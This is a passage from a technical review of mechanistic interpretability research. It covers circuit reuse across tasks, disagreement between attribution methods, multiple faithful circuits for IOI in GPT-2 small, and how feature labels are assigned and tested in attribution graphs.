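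The control has a weakness at the component level. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG includes all 28 MLP blocks in nearly every addition circuit. Removing such a circuit removes every MLP block, while the control, which removes components outside the circuit, can only remove attention heads. Some of the measured necessity may simply reflect the model's need for its MLP blocks.

If the circuits for two tasks both contain most of the MLP blocks, removing either circuit leaves the model with so little accuracy that any gap will be small. That small gap is good evidence that removing a component circuit won't disable just one of the tasks, but much weaker evidence that the tasks share a computation, because they could use the same blocks in different ways.

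Removing only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not another's avoids part of this problem. For five of the six tasks, these exclusive components mattered at least as much to the other tasks as to their own. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so a component circuit can contain parts that are specific to its task.

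The components that every task shares seem fairly general. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits found with EAP-IG, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani examined the other three, which are attention heads, on 16 prompts per task. One head in layer 4 put 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker, where heads often attend when they have no information to move. Another, in layer 15, attended mostly to the key terms of the problem, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. The third divided its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Attention weights show which tokens these heads attend to, but not what the heads write into the residual stream or what the 14 MLP blocks do.

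### Why coarse and fine units give opposite results

An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, and two prompts can both depend heavily on the block while using different neurons. The circuits for those prompts would agree if they were made of whole components but disagree if they were made of neurons. Two tasks can likewise share every block but very few neurons. Networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, as Li and Subramani point out, so tasks that rely on different features will often have to share a component.

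Li and Subramani tested whether features recur like components and are as specific as neurons. They repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with a published feature dictionary learned by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active features. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Component reuse was between 91% and 100% on every task. The specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect, but their reuse was also low. This result is preliminary, comes from one model, and doesn't address whether a feature's label holds in every context.

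The results on the IOI prompts in that experiment suggest why fine-grained circuits vary so much. 256 features recurred across prompts often enough to be included in the task's circuit, but removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features, however, made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

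That makes sense if "Mary" and "Tom" activate different features. The model could follow the same procedure on both prompts even if the most important features overlap little. Low reuse of neurons or features is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. To explain both prompts together, researchers would have to describe the varying features by their function, for example as "the features for the name that occurred once", and then test that description.

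### Two methods, one task

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that their two scoring methods found for the same task in the same model. Component overlap averaged 0.23. Between circuits for two different tasks, it averaged 0.56 when EAP-IG found both and about 0.38 when RelP found both. If the circuits were of equal size, the two methods' circuits for one task would share 37% of their components, while circuits for two different tasks would share 72% under EAP-IG and 55% under RelP.

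To estimate how the output responds to a unit, EAP-IG averages ordinary gradients, while RelP makes a single backward pass from the altered prompt, using modified rules that treat some nonlinear steps as fixed. These steps include the attention weights, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. RelP should therefore score heads such as the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit too low, because they act through the attention of later heads. The two methods' rankings are only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.36 between their scores for the components on one prompt.

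Published circuits are hard to compare when teams use different methods to find them. Suppose one team finds an addition circuit with EAP-IG, a second finds an IOI circuit with EAP-IG, and a third finds an addition circuit with RelP. A reader who compared them by overlap would probably conclude that the first addition circuit has more in common with the IOI circuit than with the other addition circuit. That result would mostly reflect which teams used the same method.

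Low overlap between circuits found by different methods is very weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. High overlap between circuits found by one method can be equally weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because even circuits for unrelated tasks reach 0.56. A fair comparison needs the same method, units and circuit size for both circuits. It also needs two reference values, the overlap between unrelated tasks and the overlap between repeated runs on one task. Many overlaps are published without the value for unrelated tasks, which makes a figure such as 0.6 hard to interpret.

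The results are somewhat better for neuron circuits. The two methods' circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.16, while the average overlap between different tasks never exceeded 0.12 in any model. For neurons, the task therefore seems to matter slightly more than the method, though the methods still disagree about most of the neurons.

### Shared heads and shared roles

An older paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), makes the best-known case for shared components. It compares IOI with a task called Coloured Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A Coloured Objects prompt gives a solved example to show the format, then lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by hand and kept the most important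 2% of heads for each. Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both.

Merullo and colleagues then looked at what the shared heads did. Both circuits begin by detecting a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy a word into the answer, as in GPT-2 small. Between these steps, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from a name. The Coloured Objects circuit instead uses three heads that the researchers call content gatherers, which pass on which object the question is about and so steer the mover heads towards the right colour. Preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

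The inhibition heads were missing from the Coloured Objects circuit, but they were still active on those prompts. They attended to all the colour words without favouring the wrong ones, which made their signal useless. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of a shared role than the 78%, because it tests what the later heads do with the signal. However, it shows what those heads can do with a clean signal, which they don't receive in the unaltered model.

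Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection applies less to this study than to most because its circuits contain only attention heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate the overlap in the 2026 experiments can't explain the 78%. Merullo and colleagues also mention a number-comparison task whose circuit in GPT-2 Small shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit. Still, they compared only one pair of tasks in detail, and chose it because the tasks seemed to need similar steps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this and a later study of IOI variants that reuse can occur, but that researchers shouldn't assume either its presence or its absence in a new setting.

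Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested role more directly in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that illustrate the same task through examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). With both styles, some attention heads produce outputs that favour words describing the task when converted directly into vocabulary scores. For capital cities, one such head favours "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" across 17 tasks.

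That percentage rests on a lenient definition. A head qualifies if just one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a prepared list for the task, in at least 10% of the prompts of that style. The evidence about role comes from a second experiment:

1. Run the model on many prompts of one style and record each lexical task head's average output. Averaging keeps information about the task and washes out the individual answers.
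2. Insert those averages, scaled up, into runs on a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't say what to do.
3. Repeat with averages from the other style and from differently worded instructions, keeping the heads and the bare prompts the same.
4. As a control, use averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency.

Averages from either style raised accuracy on the bare prompts by similar amounts, but averages from the related task did not. So the heads produce interchangeable signals across the two styles, at least as measured by accuracy. The experiment changes all the heads together, so it supports a claim about the group but doesn't show whether each head does the same thing in both styles. The group's contribution also varies by task, from about 10% of performance on some to 90% on others.

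Earlier researchers studied function vectors, internal signals that trigger a task, and found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. This is compatible with the finding that the two styles share lexical task heads, because those heads are largely separate from the function-vector heads. The two styles therefore share only part of their mechanism.

### Roles that change with context

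Head 25 in layer 16 favours "cities" on questions about capitals and "companies" on questions about who makes a product. This could be described as a change of role, or as the same role in both cases, representing the kind of answer required. Both descriptions fit Yang and colleagues' data, so a claim that a head "does the same thing" needs to specify the level of description.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed the context without changing the prompt. Their prompts contain three facts, each about whether a particular arrow is present in a small diagram, followed by a question about one of them. They used other prompts to compute the average difference in early activations when the question is about fact 2 rather than fact 1. They then added this difference to the activations in a run whose written question was about fact 1,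 and made the reverse change when the written question was about fact 2.

The edit made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differ, while random edits changed no answers. It also changed the heads. In one late head in each model, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. The description "this head carries fact 1" would therefore have stopped being true after the edit, even though the prompt was the same.

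None of these heads controls the switch alone. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored a head's output from before the edit, they reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer. The heads they tracked seem mostly to pass on a decision that is spread across the rest of the network.

They also tested whether a head's effect on later heads depends on context. They made a small change to an earlier head, recorded how a later one responded, and used the result to predict the later head's response to a different change. In Gemma, predictions based on the model's current state had 53.6% less error than predictions that averaged over the states before and after the edit. In Qwen, they had only 5.0% less error. The evidence that context changes the connection between heads, as well as what they respond to, is therefore much stronger for Gemma.

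In cases like these, a broader description can often reconcile two accounts of one head. For example, the description "carries whichever fact the question is about" holds both before and after the edit. It also predicts that the head will carry fact 3 when the question is about fact 3, which neither narrower account does. If the head doesn't carry fact 3 then, the broader description is wrong. A description such as "does whatever the task requires" is too broad to test, because it would fit any result.

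The same attention head can have opposite effects on different tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head in layer 11 that pushes against the correct answer in rule-following tasks. In the antonym task, removing this head lowers the correct answer's logit, so the head helps there. Any account of the head that covers both cases would have to explain why its effect reverses.

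Most attention heads may well have several functions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the kind of operation it served, such as copying or continuing a repeated pattern, excluding attention that heads place on a default position. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. Attention is an imperfect guide to function, but this result suggests that a name such as "Name Mover Head" describes only the part of a head's function that appears on the kind of prompt researchers studied.

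## How one behaviour can have several faithful circuits

Circuits found from different prompts may differ because the network handles those prompts differently. To rule this out, researchers can hold the network, the behaviour and the prompts fixed and look for more than one explanation that passes the usual tests. They have found many, both in toy networks and in GPT-2 small. It is harder to say how many of these explanations actually conflict, because that depends on what the tests require.

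### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to compute logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each has few enough circuits for a computer to check them all.

They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they looked for subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron in each one. In the algorithm-first search, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. Each search has two stages, and in one network all four stages had more than one perfect result:

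| Stage | Perfect results |
|---|---|
| Finding a circuit | 85 circuits |
| Assigning gates to a circuit | 536 assignments per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Matching a formula to the network | Both of the two formulas tested |
| Mapping those formulas onto neurons | 159 mappings |

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows what the disagreements can look like. It has 24 valid gate assignments. Call its first-layer neurons P and Q and its second-layer neurons R and S. In two of the assignments, P is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and Q is 1 only if both inputs are 0. R is 0 only when P is 1 and Q is 0, and S is 1 only in that same case. The four possible inputs then give these values:

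| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two assignments differ only in the last step. In one, the output neuron negates R, and in the other it copies S. Since R and S are always opposites, both are right on every input.

An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. When the network runs on the inputs 0 and 1, R is 0 and S is 1. Replacing R's value with its value from a run on 0 and 0 makes both 1. The output should then be 0 if it negates R and 1 if it copies S. The explanations are therefore incompatible in the sense defined earlier, and one experiment could refute at least one of them. The circuit-first search accepts both because it checks gates against activations from ordinary inputs, where R and S are never equal.

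Other differences among the 24 assignments are milder. In half of them P and Q swap gates, so that P is 1 only if both inputs are 0. This is possible because P's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A boundary between "0" and "1" at −0.003 gives one gate, and a boundary at 0.321 gives the other. A description that allowed P three levels would include both gates. The 45,543 assignments in the first network probably also mix real conflicts with differences of this kind. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and method of simplification but different algorithms or locations. That definition also covers redundant circuits, which can both be accurate.

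The algorithm-first search is stricter because it uses interventions. In the network with the 24 assignments, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit-first explanation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we can't use these trends to predict how many explanations they have.

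### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which makes too many possible circuits to check one by one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead found one circuit for IOI, then searched for another while penalising the edges in the first. They used the same search method both times, so the disagreement between attribution methods that Li and Subramani measured can't explain the result.

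The search builds on DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* to find standalone circuits, meaning circuits that still perform the task when every edge outside them carries zero. They call such a circuit a "sheaf", a term unrelated to the mathematical object of that name. They think a circuit that can't work by itself is rarely worth finding, and ordinary circuits often can't. On IOI, where guessing between the two names would score 50%, circuits from the edge-by-edge method of Conmy and colleagues scored 51.6% when run alone, and those from edge attribution patching scored 58.3%.

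DiscoGP gives each edge e an adjustable number lₑ, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping the edge. At each training step, the method adds noise to these numbers, rounds each edge to on or off, runs the reduced model and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Chen and colleagues minimise the sum

L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap

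where each λ sets the weight of a term. The fidelity term is low when the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The sparsity term is the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges, so it favours small circuits. The completeness term is low when the model can only guess after losing the circuit. The overlap term is new:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(lₑ)

E is the set of all edges, and R is the set of edges in the circuit already found. Each edge the new circuit shares with the old one increases the loss.

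For IOI this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt. They share only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

The circuits differ much less in their components. They share 64% of the components that appear in either, which is only a little more than the 54% expected by chance. The chance figure is high because each circuit includes around 70% of the model's components. So A and B differ mainly in how they connect a large shared set of heads and MLP blocks.

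Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other tests, mostly of grammar, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0% and accuracy above 91%. The penalty isn't essential to the result, since two IOI circuits found without it, from different random starting points, overlapped by just 18.5%.

Over 20 runs of the IOI search, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 (0.15%) appeared in all of them. Appearing in all 20 is a strict requirement, and if each run had picked 3% of the edges at random, we would expect no edge to meet it. The 11 shared edges reach over 90% accuracy on IOI when everything else is set to zero.

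### Many subsets with the same sum

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that circuits with little overlap should be common. They treat a circuit's output as a sum with one term for each edge it keeps. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some of these sums must be nearly equal.

Suppose eight edges contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to the logit difference on one prompt, and a circuit keeps four of them. There are 70 such circuits, but only 17 possible sums, from 1.4 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1, so at least five circuits must have the same sum. For example, the edges worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 add up to 2.2, and so do the other four. These two circuits share no edges, yet they give the same positive logit difference, so both favour the correct name.

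The example also shows a gap in the argument. All eight edges together give a logit difference of 4.4, so the two circuits match each other but reach only half of the full model's value. Counting can show only that two circuits resemble each other, so the proof has to assume separately that they resemble the full model.

Each additional prompt also adds sums that must match. The proof uses a coarse version of the network in which GPT-2 small would have 156 edges, one for each attention head and MLP block. That allows fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. If each logit had just ten distinguishable values, two names on 23 prompts would allow 10⁴⁶ combinations of values, so the proof would no longer guarantee that two circuits match. The finer graph from the experiments has far more circuits, about 10¹⁹³⁷ with 1,000 edges each, but by the same calculation a match would stop being guaranteed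 before 1,000 prompts.

The proof also assumes that the edges' contributions are additive. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes to a network, but A and B each remove more than 95% of the edges. The theorem makes it plausible that many circuits would pass the same test, but the evidence that this is true of GPT-2 small comes from the experiments.

### What the success criterion lets through

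Accuracy is a loose test on IOI. A circuit passes if the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one, by any margin. The full model's average logit difference is 3.56, but a circuit with a difference of 0.1 would also pass, as would one that ranked both names below an unrelated word. We should expect more circuits to pass a test that accepts a wider range of outputs.

Chen and colleagues provide a direct check of this in their experiments with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. In one version, the circuits only had to prefer the right name. In the other, they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The results for IOI were:

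| Criterion | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges shared by all runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the right name | 0.064 | 35 of 644 | 98.7% |
| Match the full output | 0.340 | 226 of 787 | 97.0% |

On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

Chen and colleagues think that matching the full output makes the circuits look artificially stable, because they have to keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing a name. That is probably part of the explanation, since the circuits grew from 320 edges to 499 on average. But the stricter criterion also rules out circuits that pick the right name in a way the model doesn't, which a study of the model's mechanism should exclude. Either way, the circuits still differ, since two of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share only about half their edges.

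The ablation method also matters. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros in the original IOI study because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They also found that zeros gave noisy results. A circuit that keeps 3% of the edges and sets the rest to zero puts nearly every component in a state that never occurred in training. An optimiser choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep could use those states to build a computation that never takes place in the normal model. Running the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small would show how much the optimiser can build this way.

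Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of ablation using the method from Conmy and colleagues, which considers edges one at a time. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, and they varied only that order. When they used values from other prompts as replacements, the resulting circuits had 174 edges in common out of 608. When they used zeros, the circuits had 302 in common out of 6,951. The circuits found with zeros were also six times as large, which complicates the comparison, but changing the order clearly made a bigger difference with zeros.

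But zero ablation can't be the whole explanation. Edge Pruning replaces the removed edges' values with those from other prompts, and its lowest overlap was only 0.064 when circuits just had to prefer the right name. A loose criterion is therefore enough to produce very different circuits.

### A circuit with three edges

The 11 edges shared by all 20 IOI circuits contain an even smaller circuit. Chen and colleagues searched every subset of the 11 and found three edges that produce the right name on 86.7% of prompts with everything else set to zero. These edges form a path from the token embeddings through the first MLP block and then one attention head to the output.

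That attention head is 10.7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. Earlier research, however, made it well known for working against the right answer. Wang and colleagues classed it as one of two Negative Name Mover Heads and found that the logit difference went up when they replaced its direct contribution to the output.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later studied the same head on ordinary web text. They describe its main job as copy suppression, which means lowering the logit of a word that earlier layers predict will be repeated from the text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

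A head that lowers the right name's score can be the core of a circuit that picks that name, probably because of the edges the circuit leaves out. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. Each has a separate input, and the three-edge circuit includes only the one to the values. With nothing arriving at its queries and keys, the head must attend equally to every token so far.

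If the head attends equally to all 14 tokens in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", each token gets 1/14 of its attention. Suppose full attention to a name would lower that name's logit by 14. The logit for "Mary" then falls by 1, and the logit for "John" falls by 2 because the name occurs twice, which leaves "Mary" with the higher logit.

If this is right, the circuit has solved IOI by penalising repetition. It should rank a name that isn't in the sentence, such as "Sarah", above both "Mary" and "John", which the accuracy test wouldn't detect. It should do no better than chance when both names occur equally often, and should choose the wrong name when the recipient's name occurs more often. These predictions would be easy to test. McDougall and colleagues examined the same route in the model's parameters, from the embeddings through the first MLP block to the head's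 values and output. They found that for 85% of the vocabulary, a word the head attends to is among the ten words it suppresses most.

The two accounts of head 10.7 are therefore compatible. In both, the head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. In the full model, other heads have already promoted "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and reduces its lead over "John". In the three-edge circuit, the head attends to everything and lowers "John" more than "Mary". But the three-edge circuit doesn't describe how the full model performs IOI, because the head has the opposite effect on the answer in the full model.

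Another experiment is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all the others in place:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the single removals that no one edge in this path is indispensable, but that doesn't explain the sudden drop when a second edge is removed. The results don't fit a model that depends on the path or one that can manage without it. If the model depended on the path, removing any one edge would break it, and removing another would make little further difference. If the model could manage without the path, removing all three edges would be harmless.

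Removing the last two edges gives the strangest result. Without its edge to the output, head 10.7 can affect the answer only through the MLP block in its own layer and the final layer. Cutting the head's value input as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. This cut would be expected to do little further damage, because McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary text most of the head's effect goes directly to the output. Guessing would give about 50%, but the model gives the wrong name a higher score on about two thirds of the prompts, which the copy-suppression account doesn't predict. Someone should repeat the measurement, and record the logits as well as the accuracy, before anyone draws conclusions from it about the full model.

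Chen and colleagues also searched for IOI circuits without the three edges, but found none with more than 80% accuracy. Removing the edges from the circuits they already had reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. However, when they searched separately on prompts that mention the recipient first and prompts that mention the giver first, they found small circuits that worked well without these edges. They take this to mean that even the core is dispensable.

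Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of one task often fail to transfer, which gives some support for splitting the task this way. But splitting the task also makes it easier. If the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name in the sentence, without detecting which name occurs twice. So these circuits may not be alternative ways of performing IOI. Testing each one on the other name order would help settle this, because a circuit that only copies the name in a fixed position should then output the wrong name.

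### Parallel mechanisms, backups and artefacts

Two faithful circuits for one behaviour can come about in at least three ways. The network may run two mechanisms in parallel, both of them active on every prompt. It may run one mechanism and have a backup that takes over only after damage. Or one or both circuits may be artefacts, which pass the test when run alone but don't correspond to anything the intact network does. Removing one circuit from the intact network and watching the other helps to tell these apart:

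| Relation between circuits A and B | After removing A from the intact network | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel mechanisms | Behaviour survives | Much the same as before |
| B is a backup for A | Behaviour mostly survives | Changes in response to the damage |
| B is an artefact | No reason to expect survival | In the intact network, differs from when B runs alone |

The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are the standard example of backups. After removing the three Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues picked out eight other heads that now had the greatest direct effect on the answer. Before the removal, only four of the eight had behaved much like Name Mover Heads, while two had copied both names equally and two had mostly attended to the giver. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during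 training, so that it learns to work without them.

Some of this compensation happens because the negative heads suppress less, not because a second mechanism takes over. Suppose the Name Mover Heads contribute 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads −2 and everything else 2.5, for a total of 3.5. Removing the Name Mover Heads would leave 0.5 if nothing else changed. But the negative heads suppress names that other heads have promoted, so they now have less to suppress. If their contribution shrinks from −2 to −0.5, the total is 2 instead of 0.5, even though no other head has taken over the copying.

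The figures in that example are invented, but McDougall and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2 small. For each head after the Name Mover Heads, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before and after the damage. Head 10.7 and the other negative head accounted for 39% of the total compensation. There was also real backup, as other heads that had contributed little beforehand began to push towards the right name. Copy suppression also appeared in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason for the negative heads' part of the compensation.

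Chen and colleagues argue that circuits like A and B are already active when the model runs normally, and so aren't backups. But their own removal test makes it hard to see A and B as independent parallel mechanisms. When they removed A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%) were still in place. If B were a complete second mechanism running alongside A, the model should have kept working unless the 96 shared edges were crucial to both circuits.

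A and B may well be closer to one small shared mechanism with different surrounding edges than to two separate mechanisms. All 20 circuits from the repeated searches include the three-edge core, and on average such circuits fall to near chance without it. Alternatively, B may work only when the rest of the model is inactive, which would make it an artefact. To find out, one could compare the values on B's edges when B runs alone with their values in the intact model, or remove A but keep the 96 shared edges.

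The method would also have trouble finding truly parallel mechanisms. The completeness term rewards a circuit whose removal reduces the model to chance performance. If two independent mechanisms each sufficed for IOI, removing either one would leave the other working, so each would score badly on completeness, and the search would favour a circuit whose removal disrupted both. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether GPT-2 small has parallel mechanisms for IOI.

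### When two circuits contradict each other

Circuits A and B don't contradict each other, because the tests kept different edges active. They would do so only if each came with a further claim about the intact model, for example that the model performs IOI only through that circuit.

In a small example from the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. On ordinary prompts, the simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. But if the simpler circuit were a full account of the model, the model would fail at the task without its Name Mover Heads, and it doesn't.

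To catch such failures, Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness that is stricter than the one in DiscoGP. If C is the circuit, M is the full model and F is the average logit difference, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every set of components K in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts. There are far too many sets to try them all. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. So even the best-known circuit in the field makes some wrong predictions about the model under damage.

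The two gate assignments for the XOR network contradict each other because they predict different outputs when R and S are both 1. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The comparison doesn't fit these two assignments, since an experiment could distinguish them.

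They also consider a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each serves its purpose. A, B and perhaps even the three-edge circuit would do for someone who only wants a small program that prefers the right name. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing head 10.7 needs to know what the head does when it receives all its inputs. The three-edge circuit would lead them to expect that strengthening the head helps the model choose "Mary", but in the full model it should do the opposite.

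## Whether a feature name means the same thing in every context

Circuits made of heads and edges show which parts of a network matter, but not what information passes between them. To describe that information, researchers use features and give them names such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They then use the same name to explain every prompt on which the feature is active, which implies that the feature means the same thing each time. If it doesn't, two explanations can be inconsistent about what the network is doing even though they use the same name.

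### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, researchers usually start by running the model over a large collection of text, recording the feature's activation at every token, and reading the passages where it is highest (the top-activating examples). If those passages are all about Texas, they name the feature "Texas". They may also check which output tokens the feature directly promotes, which yields names like "say a capital". A language model can write the labels automatically, though *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) generally found human labels more reliable. Researchers can then test a name by raising or lowering the feature's activation during a run (steering) and checking whether the output changes as the name implies.

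Top examples and steering support different parts of a feature's name. Top examples show when the feature is active, and steering shows what it does on the prompts tested. A feature could be active on the same words everywhere and still have different effects in different contexts.

Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a feature's name completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. One feature had seemed to stand for any sum ending in 5, but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and at most 200 of those add such a pair, so the original name would be wrong for at least 800 sums. Nobody can list every relevant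 input for a feature related to refusing requests, so such a mistake would be much harder to notice there.

### One dictionary, a separate graph for each prompt

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers build attribution graphs from named features. Each graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how they affected each other and the next token. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that Ameisen and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the residual stream activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the MLP outputs at its own layer and later ones.

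The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the MLP blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for the blocks in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore build a "local replacement model":

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
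2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features, and hold the recorded values fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

On that prompt, the result has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is now simply

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

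where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The input to t is the sum of these effects, plus those of the error terms and the prompt's tokens.

The encoder and decoder vectors are the same for every prompt, and so is the part of w that goes straight through the residual stream. The part that goes through attention heads depends on where the heads attend. For example, suppose a feature with activation 2 affects a feature at a later token through one head, and the fixed vectors contribute a factor of 0.5. If the head puts 80% of its attention on the earlier token, the edge has strength 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. On a prompt where the head puts only 10% there, the strength is 0.1. The two graphs would contain the same features with very different connections, and neither would explain the difference, because the attention pattern is treated as given in both.

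Sometimes the attention pattern is most of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step, in which a head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

Error terms also change from prompt to prompt, and they have no interpretation. When Haiku refused a malware request containing words with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated them.

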